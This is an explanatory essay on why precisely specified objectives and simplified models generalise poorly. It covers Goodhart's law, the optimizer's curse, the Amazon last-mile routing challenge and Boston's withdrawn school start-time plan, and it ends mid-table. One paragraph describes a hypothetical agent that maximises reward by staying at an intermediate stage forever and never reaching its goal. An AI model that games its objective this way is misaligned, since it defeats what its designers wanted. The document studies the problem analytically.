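# Why precisely specified objectives and reductive models of complex systems often generalise poorly

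## Targets, specifications and models

To solve a problem with mathematics, people must first state it exactly, and to study a large system with equations, they must leave most of it out. In both cases, they work on a smaller, more definite substitute for the original. This is often harmless, but a correctly calculated answer that is perfect for the substitute can still be poor for the original.

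Students of elementary calculus learn that a sphere encloses a given volume with the least surface. A one-litre sphere is 12.4 centimetres across and has a surface of about 484 square centimetres, compared with 554 for the best closed cylinder. A dairy that wanted to save glass and specified only "least surface for one litre" would have to make round milk bottles, which would roll off the table, pack badly in a crate and have no neck to pour from. The statistician John Tukey (1962) remarked in *The Future of Data Analysis* that nobody complains when real milk bottles have a different shape, because everyone understands that the exercise is oversimplified and offers "guidance, not the answer".

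### The terms

The *target* is what someone wants to achieve, predict or understand, whether or not anyone can write it down. The dairy's target is a bottle that is cheap to make and easy to store and pour. The *specification* is the exactly stated problem that people solve in place of the target, including its objective, its constraints and any test of success. The dairy's specification is to minimise the bottle's surface area with its volume fixed at one litre.

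A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the target. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. A proxy can fall short in several ways. It may cover only some of the features that matter, as surface area does for bottles. It may cover all of them but combine them too simply, for example by weighting them equally because nobody knows the right weights. Or it may measure something that nobody values in itself but that correlates with something people do value.

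The *discrepancy* is the difference between the proxy's value and the target's value for a given option. If a student scores 80 on a test, and her command of the subject would merit 65 on the same scale, the discrepancy is 15 points. In symbols, with P for the proxy, T for the target and x for the option:

d(x) = P(x) − T(x)

The same 15-point discrepancy for every student would not change their ranking. Discrepancies cause problems when they vary between options. How serious the problems are depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a search selects for high proxy values. An employer who hires the top scorer on a test from three thousand applicants applies much more of it than one who hires the top scorer from three.

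A *reduced model* represents a complex system with far fewer parts or parameters than the system has. An article in Amstat News (2015), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, describes the control system that keeps a spacecraft from tumbling. Engineers design it with Newton's mechanics, which is wrong by the standard of relativity and quantum theory but accurate enough for the job. Using the newer physics would make the calculation intractable.

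*Generalisation* means performing acceptably on cases or under conditions not used to build the model or choose the solution. For example, a forecast fitted to January's rail passenger numbers generalises to June if it is still about right then. *Overfitting* means fitting accidental features of the data or conditions used for building, which worsens performance elsewhere. A curve with enough bends can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and be far from the eleventh.

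People make and use specifications and reduced models in much the same way. They pick out a few features of something larger, check the result over a limited range, and then use it outside that range. Test scores may track learning closely in schools where teachers give the test little thought, but that doesn't show whether they still will when teachers' pay depends on the scores. Similarly, a chemist may find that a straight line closely fits a reaction's yield over the temperatures tried, without having checked whether it fits in a reactor running fifty degrees hotter.

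Objectives and models differ in how people use them. People use an objective to compare options and choose the one with the highest value. A large discrepancy between the objective and what they want can therefore determine the outcome even if it affects only a few unusual options, because one of those may have the highest value. People use a model to predict or explain, so its errors matter in the conditions that actually occur. Even a large error about a remote condition does no harm until that condition arises.

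Someone who looks for the best policy inside a simulation takes on the risks of both a proxy and a reduced model, because the search can settle on the policy whose results the model most overstates. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, coin the name "model-land" for the hypothetical world where simulations are perfect, so the best policy in the simulation is always a good one in reality.

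### Why people specify and simplify

Simplification carries risks, but people can rarely work with the whole problem. The spacecraft engineers could not compute with modern physics, and such limits justify a great deal of simplification. But tractability is also used as an excuse. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* charges many statisticians with pursuing "mathematically tractable alternatives" that may mislead the researcher they are meant to help. It adds that standard methods could have handled some of its examples correctly. In those cases the full question was manageable, but nobody had worked out what it was.

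People also use proxies because they are easier to measure. Health depends on many things that are difficult to observe, whereas a cheap device can count steps. Neth acknowledges that people can use proxies to make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure, so distortion alone does not show that a proxy leaves people worse off.

A number fixed in advance also lets outsiders hold a contractor or a ministry to account, since they can see whether it delivered. It appears to remove personal judgement too, and Tukey thought this appearance explained much of his colleagues' fondness for optimal procedures. When pressed, he wrote, they would agree that the optimum depends on the assumptions and criteria, and that choosing those may involve judgement. Fewer people examine the judgement made at that earlier stage.

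Another respectable attraction of models is proof. Thompson and Smith observe that within model-land everything is well defined, the statistical methods are all valid and researchers can prove theorems. Tukey quotes the statistician Jack Kiefer, who wanted procedures "which are proved to be good" and distrusted nice-looking ones that merely appealed to intuition. Kiefer's rational approach was to state the problem and the criterion, find the design that fits, and refuse to alter the criterion afterwards to rescue a favourite. George Barnard objected that this was deductive rather than rational. He preferred to start from designs already in use, see what they achieved and improve on them, adjusting designs and criteria to fit each other. Kiefer's rule guards against rationalising a prejudice, but it can leave people stuck with a criterion that someone wrote down too early, which Barnard's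 approach helps to avoid. The round milk bottle example supports Barnard, and Tukey lists as one benefit of optimising that a silly optimum gives people a reason to re-examine the criterion.

Finally, a small problem is easier to understand. In *Toy problems*, the applied mathematician John Cook recalls a project so complex that the write-up of its simplified version passed 100 pages, and the team had to simplify the problem again. A modeller commenting on the post adds that a toy model often makes it easier to see which effects are critical and which to discard. Cook also relays the statistician Charles Geyer's warning that unless the teacher points out which features of a toy problem resemble real applications, readers may draw conclusions that do not hold for those applications. This advice is hard to follow because, as another commenter replies, real applications vary and some resemble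 the toy problem.

### First statements of the idea

Statistics students learn about two kinds of error in hypothesis testing, rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. In a paper on bad statistical advice, *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, A. W. Kimball (1957) added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem".

In his first example, an engineer studying corrosion brings a statistician nineteen particle sizes, ranging from 25.6 down to 0.7. The engineer explains that his method cannot detect anything smaller, and asks for the mean and variance of the whole distribution, which he assumes is normal (a bell curve). The statistician gives him a reprint on bell curves with one end cut off, and both leave satisfied. But the engineer had let the material settle in a liquid and calculated, at various times, what percentage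 of the particles exceeded a certain diameter. The nineteen numbers were diameters set by the elapsed times, not a sample of particle sizes, as the even steps of a tenth between the last ten show. The real data were the percentages. The mistake surfaced only because one of the engineer's results lay far outside the range of a table in the reprint.

In another of Kimball's cases, a geneticist comparing neutrons with gamma rays knew that gamma rays made up about 7 per cent of his neutron dose, so he cut the recorded dose by 7 per cent. But he still counted the mutations that the gamma rays caused. A young statistician fitted a line to the mismatched figures without asking what the "correction" was. Kimball blamed such errors on poor communication and thought patience and persistent questioning would prevent most of them.

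Tukey was less hopeful that questions would do it. In 1962 he wrote that he preferred "an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague" to "an exact answer to the wrong question, which can always be made precise", because an analyst's knowledge of what the problem really is will be approximate at best. An exact criterion is therefore more precise than anyone's knowledge of the problem, and Tukey wrote of comparing methods by "a precise (and thereby inadequate) criterion". He accepted such comparisons but wanted people to value the rougher work that comes earlier, such as noticing a problem or trying a few competing techniques. He quoted George Kimball (not the Kimball of the third error), who had often seen someone beat a "best" solution by pointing out a variable that nobody had suspected.

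David Hand, a statistician, has "never been entirely convinced" by Tukey's maxim, and sets it beside George Box's remark about a big and a small approximation. As an article in the magazine Significance explains, the big approximation is the step from the real question to a statistical one, and the small approximation is whatever it takes to solve the statistical one. For the bottle, choosing "least surface" is the big approximation and rounding the radius is the small one. Hand's doubt seems fair, because an answer to the right question can be too vague to use, and an exact answer to a nearly right question can be excellent. The maxim works as a warning that the larger error tends to be in the choice of question, but it would be a poor rule for choosing between two actual answers.

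Kimball and Tukey both assume that there is a right question, but *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) denies this for social policy. It argues that planners' "wicked" problems have no definitive formulation, and that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. Rittel and Webber wrote that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" to such problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". If they are right, the residents and drivers in a dispute over where to build a motorway have different problems, so Kimball's persistent questioning will not uncover a single true one, and any exact specification will favour one side. The argument does not apply to bottles or spacecraft, where the people involved broadly agree on what they want.

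A proxy can become unreliable when people act on it, as the economist Charles Goodhart observed in monetary policy while at the Bank of England. His account, reposted online in 2018 as *Goodhart's law*, begins in the early 1970s, when central banks wanted to control inflation and began using the quantity of money as a guide. Each country tended to choose the measure of money, or monetary aggregate, that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust might explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

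He meant it as a humorous aside and, by his own description, based it only on "some limited empirical observation". Better support came later, in a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, which reports work by Andersen across a range of developed economies. In each country the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the others, which suggests that people responded to the targeting. Part of the collapse may also come from how the target is chosen, since the aggregate that looks steadiest over a few years probably owes some of its steadiness to luck. The best-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is a number to hit, which is a proxy for what people wanted.

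Box (1976) is the standard text on models and the usual citation for the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. It contains only the first half of the saying. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the full version to a 1978 talk, printed in 1979. In the 1976 paper, Box argued that because no amount of elaboration will produce a correct model, scientists should look for an economical one and worry selectively: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." He noted that normal distributions and straight lines never exist in nature, but a statistician who assumes both can often derive results that match the real world closely enough.

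Thompson and Smith ask whether a model has *adequacy for purpose*, meaning that it is good enough for one stated use, and point out that even the best available model may not be. Some failures are obvious in advance, as when a dairy sees that a round bottle won't work, but central banks discovered the problem with their monetary aggregates only after they had built policy on them. This raises the questions of when success on a proxy carries over to what it represents, and how anyone could know before relying on it.

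## What a precise objective leaves out

### Delivery routes

A delivery van driver has to visit every address and return to the depot. The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the order of stops with the least total travel time, given the time from each stop to every other. With 148 stops there are about 10^258 possible orders, but software can now find the best one for a problem of this size. If only travel time mattered, the problem of planning a single van's route would be nearly solved.

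In 2021 Amazon and MIT ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition that scored entries on how closely their routes matched those of good drivers. Amazon released data on 6,112 real routes from 17 American depots, with an average of 148 stops. The data included travel times between stops, each stop's delivery zone, some target delivery times and the order in which the driver had visited the stops. Amazon also rated each route's quality as high, medium or low, using criteria it did not disclose. The organisers tested entries on 3,072 further routes that they kept hidden. The score combined differences in the order of stops with differences in travel time. A perfect match scored 0 and a random order about 0.92.

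In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the program that won the $100,000 first prize. They computed the fastest possible tours for 1,107 highly rated routes on which the driver had delivered everything. These tours averaged 181 minutes of travel, while the drivers' own averaged 204, or 12.9 per cent longer. The paper quotes Amazon's explanation that drivers often depart from computed routes because they know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops go together.

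The team had no list of these considerations, so they looked for patterns in what the drivers did. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. Forcing the fastest tours to do the same added 3.5 per cent to the travel time but brought them closer to the drivers'. To guess the order of the zones, the program found a past route from the same depot with many zones in common and borrowed its order. The zone codes contained another pattern. A driver might go through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then come back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, much as people mow a lawn. Each rule improved the match on the 1,107 routes:

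| Tour | Score (0 = the driver's own route) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Fastest tour | 0.070 |
| Fastest tour that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with zone order from a similar past route | 0.032 |
| The same, with rules from the zone codes | 0.020 |

To apply the rules, the program repeatedly cuts a tour in three or four places and reconnects the pieces in another order. It accepts the change only if the new tour is shorter and its total penalty for broken rules is no higher. The penalty test rejected over 90 per cent of the changes that would have saved travel time. On the hidden routes, an earlier version of the program scored 0.0248, ahead of the runner-up's 0.0353.

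Amazon had specified target delivery times, but these turned out to matter little. The drivers' tours missed 647 of them across some 163,000 stops, and tours computed without regard to them missed only slightly more. When Cook and colleagues added the target times to their full set of rules, the resulting tours matched the drivers' less closely. Few stops had a demanding target, which may be why drivers paid the targets little attention.

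Resemblance to a driver's route is itself only a proxy for route quality, because a driver may take a longer route out of habit. The drivers also started from routes that Amazon's software had proposed. Because Amazon did not release those routes, Cook and colleagues could not tell how much their rules reflected drivers' judgement rather than Amazon's planning. The extra 23 minutes show that something besides travel time shaped the routes, but some of that time may have been wasted.

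### Boston's school start times

Bus costs depend on when schools start, because one bus can serve several schools only if their start times are far enough apart. In 2016 Boston Public Schools launched a competition to find a better way to plan bus routes and start times. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won it.

Their start-time algorithm had a fairly broad objective. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), it moved high schools later, saved money and cut bus travel by up to a million miles a year. It also followed the district's guidelines on reducing the gap in start times between white and minority pupils, and allowed for pupils who needed wheelchair-friendly buses or collection from home. The search covered some 10^120 options in about thirty minutes. K-12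 Dive reports that roughly three-quarters of high-school pupils would have started at a time better suited to their age.

Much of the burden would have fallen on younger children. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) explains that officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to control transport costs. WBUR (2017) reported new times for 105 of the city's 125 schools, with some elementary schools starting as early as 7:15. The Boston Teachers Union, which campaigned against the plan, said nearly half of elementary pupils would have moved to 7:30 or earlier. In CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*, a parent whose school was to move from 9:30 to 7:15 said that, with the after-school programme, children would have been there for over eleven hours. Parents also objected that earlier dismissal would leave them paying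 for more after-school care. Equity was one of the plan's aims, but the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, was among the groups that expected it to harm families of colour disproportionately, as Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports.

Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December 2017, before any school had changed its hours. In a letter published in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the new schedule would have supported pupils' academic success, but said it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The aims he listed for the policy were fairer start times, later starts for secondary schools, earlier release for elementary pupils and priority for the most medically fragile, and did not include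 limiting disruption to families. "Than we intended" suggests that officials had expected some disruption, so they may have given it too little weight rather than forgotten it.

Adding a term for disruption would not have settled the matter, because someone would still have had to decide how much each group's disruption counted. The union acknowledged that the cancellation was difficult news for schools that started at 9:30 and finished after 4:10, and for families who had welcomed later high-school start times. These families had different problems from the parents of seven-year-olds, as Rittel and Webber would have expected. The algorithm's unacceptable optimum was still useful in the way Tukey described, because it brought the conflict into view. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) observes that few parents had previously considered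 how high-school start times affect teenagers' sleep.

The district did keep the team's bus-routing algorithm, which assigns pupils to stops, joins stops into routes and allocates buses. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that it cut the fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017 and that the district used it for two consecutive years. Routing was a narrower problem than choosing start times. School hours stayed the same, so cutting costs could not rearrange families' days in the same way. Even so, Delarue told Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) that nothing could replace the route managers, who talk to drivers, principals and parents.

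### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

The Boston objective included many things, but optimising it still sacrificed something that mattered. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer a general explanation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They had AI systems in mind, but Neth points out that their model also covers cases such as using test scores as a proxy for education.

The model describes the state of the world as a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), each measuring one feature that people value. The true value u(s) rises with every feature. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where c is a function that increases with every feature. Each feature also has a lower bound.

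When a proxy is maximised within a resource limit, every feature it omits must be at its lower bound. If an omitted feature were above that bound, reducing it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on that feature. Those resources could then increase a feature the proxy does include. This would raise the proxy's value, so the original state could not have been the maximum.

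This can happen without anyone being hostile to the unmentioned features, because they use resources and the proxy gives no credit for them. It does depend on the features competing for resources, though, and that competition was weak in the Amazon routes. An objective of travel time alone does not include zones, yet the fastest tours scored 0.07, against 0.92 for a random order. Delivering to neighbouring addresses together saves time anyway, so minimising travel time preserved most of the pattern that drivers followed. Before worrying about an omitted feature, it is therefore worth asking whether sacrificing it would improve the objective.

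Neth gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Suppose people value two things equally, say happiness x and beauty y, so that the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them as follows:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state divides the resources equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10. Then x and y are each about 3.32, and the total is 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise x alone. This reduces y to 0 and leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

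The table shows a search that starts at (3, 3). The search raises x while spare resources remain, then raises it further by reducing y.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The early gains are real because they come from spare resources. After that, each increase in x requires a larger reduction in y than the last. By the end, y falls by a whole unit for a gain of 0.08 in x. The proxy rises at every step, so watching it alone won't reveal when things start to get worse.

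Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar curve when they simulated a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only two of the four in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, the true value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level.

### When maximising the proxy does harm

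In Neth's example, the proxy's maximum is the same wherever the search begins. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 for people who start at (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for people who start at (2, 2), even though the search eliminates beauty. Reducing an unmentioned feature to its minimum can even be the right thing to do. Suppose that the true value is x + 2y, that x + y can be at most 5, and that the proxy is y. Putting everything into y maximises both the proxy and the true value, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

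The theorem therefore implies nothing about harm without a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use compactness, which requires that, for any level of true value, the states that are both feasible and at least that valuable form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or not valuable enough. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every proxy of this kind and every level of true value, maximising the proxy pushes the true value below that level, provided that the lower bound on a feature the proxy omits is low enough.

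Neth thinks that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the features' lower bounds are low enough, so it is of little use when they aren't. His two-feature example satisfies compactness, but people who start at (2, 2) still gain because y cannot fall below zero.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. If the total x + y in the same example is passed through an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1, the ranking of states stays the same, and maximising x still leads to the same bad outcome. But every state is now worth at least 0, however low y falls, so the set of feasible states worth at least 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact. A condition for harm should not depend on whether people rate outcomes from 0 to 1 or on a scale with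 no lower limit.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in any affordable state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Minimal Balance guarantees that the proxy's maximum falls short of the best possible state. This is a weak objection to the proxy, since most people never expected to reach that state. Actual Balance gives the stronger guarantee that the proxy's maximum is worse than leaving things alone. In the example, Minimal Balance holds at every starting point. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), where the true value is 6 and no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

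These conditions also require less precision about value. For Minimal Balance, people need only know which states are best, and for Actual Balance they need only rank states. Neth applies the idea to a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first this may help its research, and the department might accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it.

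Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem already establishes that the search will reduce every unmentioned feature to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. The assumption is still useful because people can often judge, without measuring anything, whether the objective omits something whose complete loss no gain in the objective could make up for. A department head can judge that this is true of the significance of papers, despite having no scale for significance.

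Neth also defines two measures of the loss from maximising a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable true value minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 in value to learn the true value and maximise that instead. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value at the start minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. This is 1.75 for a start at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, for a start at (2, 2). Calculating either loss exactly requires the true value, which people using a proxy don't know, so in practice these would be rough estimates. The two measures still separate complaints that people tend to confuse, that a proxy is imperfect and that maximising it is worse than doing nothing.

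Neth acknowledges the model's limits. It includes no random error in the proxy and no people who change their behaviour in response to it. Its results also concern only the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives. But "long run" here means that the search has gone nearly as far as it can, which may not take long. A department might take years to fill journals with variations on one paper, whereas Boston's algorithm needed about half an hour, and a later version of Cook and colleagues' program can come within 0.004 per cent of the fastest possible delivery tour in one second on a laptop. When people adopt a solver's answer all at once, they skip the early stage in which the proxy and the true value rise together.

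The model is also mainly about proxies that leave features out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends it to objectives that cover every attribute people care about, and identifies conditions under which maximising such an objective can still be catastrophic.

Objectives can also go wrong by including too much. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. An intermediate stage is useful only as a means to the goal. If the proxy objective gives the agent just M/20 for each moment at that stage, the agent earns the highest average reward by staying there forever and never reaching the goal, even though the objective still includes the goal at its full value.

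### Holding things constant, changing the proxy and stopping

If the trouble comes from trading away features the objective doesn't mention, one remedy is to forbid such trades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the search keeps every unmentioned feature at its present level, and the proxy values the remaining features correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. The rule does well in Neth's example. Starting from (3, 3) with y fixed at 3, the search can raise x to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, almost the best possible. Starting from (2, 2), it reaches (4, 2), for a total of 6.

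It is hard to hold constant something that nobody has listed or can measure, but people can sometimes do it indirectly. A limit on how far any Boston school's hours could move would have protected many family arrangements that the district had no way of recording, such as those built around grandparents' work shifts or swimming lessons. It would also have reduced the benefits, including the later start for teenagers, and preserved existing inequities.

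Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more ambitious remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, someone works out every feature's *sensitivity*, which is the gain in true value from a little more of that feature divided by the added cost. The next proxy includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the search holds the rest constant while it moves resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little more x costs four times as much as a little more y, so y is four times as sensitive and the search should move resources back to it. The process continues until all the sensitivities are equal and no trade between features can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it reaches the best state under compactness and some conditions on the shapes of the value and cost functions.

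Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this remedy requires. Working out the sensitivities means measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that could maximise true value directly. He still accepts that changing a proxy over time can help. He also considers using several proxies at once and checking that all of them do well, but they can all leave out the same unmeasured feature.

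The routing challenge suggests that a workable version needs a record of people's choices to check the objective against. Cook and colleagues repeatedly compared their objective's best tours with the drivers', adding a rule when they noticed a difference. They never measured parking or traffic, or learnt why drivers liked to finish a zone, but they had thousands of routes by people who knew such things, so they could see how to revise the objective. Boston's planners had no comparable record of what families would accept, and found out only when parents saw the timetable.

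Neth's most modest proposal is that people maximise the best proxy they have, watch whether the true value is rising or falling, and stop if it falls. They then look for a better proxy and try again. They need to know only the direction of change, not the amount. In the example, someone who starts at (3, 3) and stops at the first sign of decline keeps nearly all of the gain and ends up near 6.58.

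This works only if the decline is gradual. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the worst case, in which the search destroys a huge amount of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. Any delay in stopping could then be ruinous, so the only safe policy is never to start. They call this result unsatisfying and then assume an efficient search, which reduces unmentioned features only where this allows the proxy to increase. Under that assumption, they can guarantee an improvement close to the starting point if the proxy consists of the most sensitive features. An efficient search also gives people time to react if it moves slowly enough.

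People also have to notice the decline. Neth points out that a true value that depends on unmeasured things is hard to track, and that the damage may come late. When things get worse, the cause may be a natural disaster rather than the proxy. An institution may also have legal or organisational reasons to carry on. These objections are serious in the cases where people most need a proxy. For example, a department whose papers are losing significance may not find out for a decade, since it takes about that long to see which papers mattered.

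Boston did stop in time. Each family could see in the published timetable when its school day would begin, so those who stood to lose could see the harm before it happened. But stopping meant rejecting the whole plan, including the later high-school starts, which most of the objectors did not oppose. UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules* describes Delarue's later work on start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. There, policymakers used interactive tools to explore many possible schedules before choosing one, and the district adopted new times for the 2021–22 school year.

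## What stronger optimisation does to a proxy

### How far off a proxy has to be

A proxy that is nearly right about every option is safe to maximise, however hard people search. Suppose that the proxy P never differs from the target T by more than e. Let a be the option with the highest proxy value and b the option with the highest target value. Then:

T(a) ≥ P(a) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ T(b) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the discrepancy, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy value than a. So choosing by the proxy loses at most 2e. For example, if every candidate's test score is within 3 points of the score their knowledge merits, the top scorer is at most 6 points worse than the best candidate, however many people take the test.

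A large loss therefore requires a large discrepancy, either at the chosen option or at the best one. People rarely adopt a proxy that is badly wrong about ordinary options. More often they check it on those options, find it close, and then search among options that nobody has checked. The proxy then fails to generalise, and making it more exact on ordinary options does nothing to prevent that.

Approximation still matters when the options are close together. If the ten best candidates are within 6 points of each other, errors of 3 points could put any of them first. Random error often has no fixed limit, so the largest error tends to grow with the number of options.

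*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail. In *regressional* failure, the proxy is the target plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In *extremal* failure, the search reaches options so unusual that the usual relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. In *causal* failure, the two are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so padding an answer would not improve it. In *adversarial* failure, someone else manipulates the proxy.

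*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. The objection is reasonable, because regressional failure can leave people overestimating a choice that is still good. Goodhart's central banks had a worse problem, since their monetary aggregates stopped working as guides at all.

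### Why the winner disappoints

Decision analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten such projects, the average shortfall is 1.54.

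The proof resembles that of the 2e bound. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the truly best project's, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best project, whose overestimate averages zero.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Errors shared between the options also reduce the disappointment. When several plans for an oil field rely on the same estimate of the oil in the ground, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers the estimated value of every plan, so it does less to favour one over another.

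The same thing happens when people select by a proxy. Suppose the target and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is their sum. The table gives averages for the option with the highest proxy value.

| Options compared | Winner's proxy value | Winner's target value | Highest target value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
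| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

On average, the winner's target value is half its proxy value, because the target and the discrepancy vary equally and so contribute equally to a high score. The gap between the winner's proxy and target values grows from 1.09 with ten options to 2.72 with ten thousand. The target value rises too, so in this example stronger optimisation still improves the result, even though it makes the proxy a less accurate forecast of it.

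Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and use Bayes' rule to combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand. In the table's example, this means halving every score. *Embedded Agency* accordingly calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat. The correction changes the forecast, but it can change the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the true values of a company's projects average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A project with an estimate of 3 and an error standard deviation of 2 has a corrected value of 0.6. A project with an estimate of only 2 but an error standard deviation of 1 has a corrected value of 1.0, so the company should prefer it.

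The difficulty is knowing where the probabilities come from, a question Ben-Haim (2019) raises in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. He considers another approach, in which people set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that would still meet it despite the largest error in its estimate. If the company can accept 0, the project with the estimate of 3 fails once the estimate is too high by more than 1.5 of its standard deviations, while the project with the estimate of 2 can tolerate an error of 2 standard deviations. Both methods favour the lower estimate here, but with a minimum of 2.5 Ben-Haim's would favour the higher one, because the estimate of 2 is already below the minimum. His approach needs no prior beliefs, though people must still know roughly how large the errors are and be able to name a minimum.

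An organisation can estimate the correction from a long record of similar decisions. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version of this correction reduced the bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. They found that it did so even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

### Why rare, enormous errors matter

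Halving the score works because very large values are extremely rare on a normal curve. Quantities with a *heavy tail*, such as insurance losses, take very large values much more often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a proxy depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal.

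To see why, suppose the target is still normal and independent of the discrepancy, but the discrepancy follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The table compares the average target value of options with a given proxy score in the two cases.

| Proxy score | Average target, normal discrepancy | Average target, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
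| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.03 |

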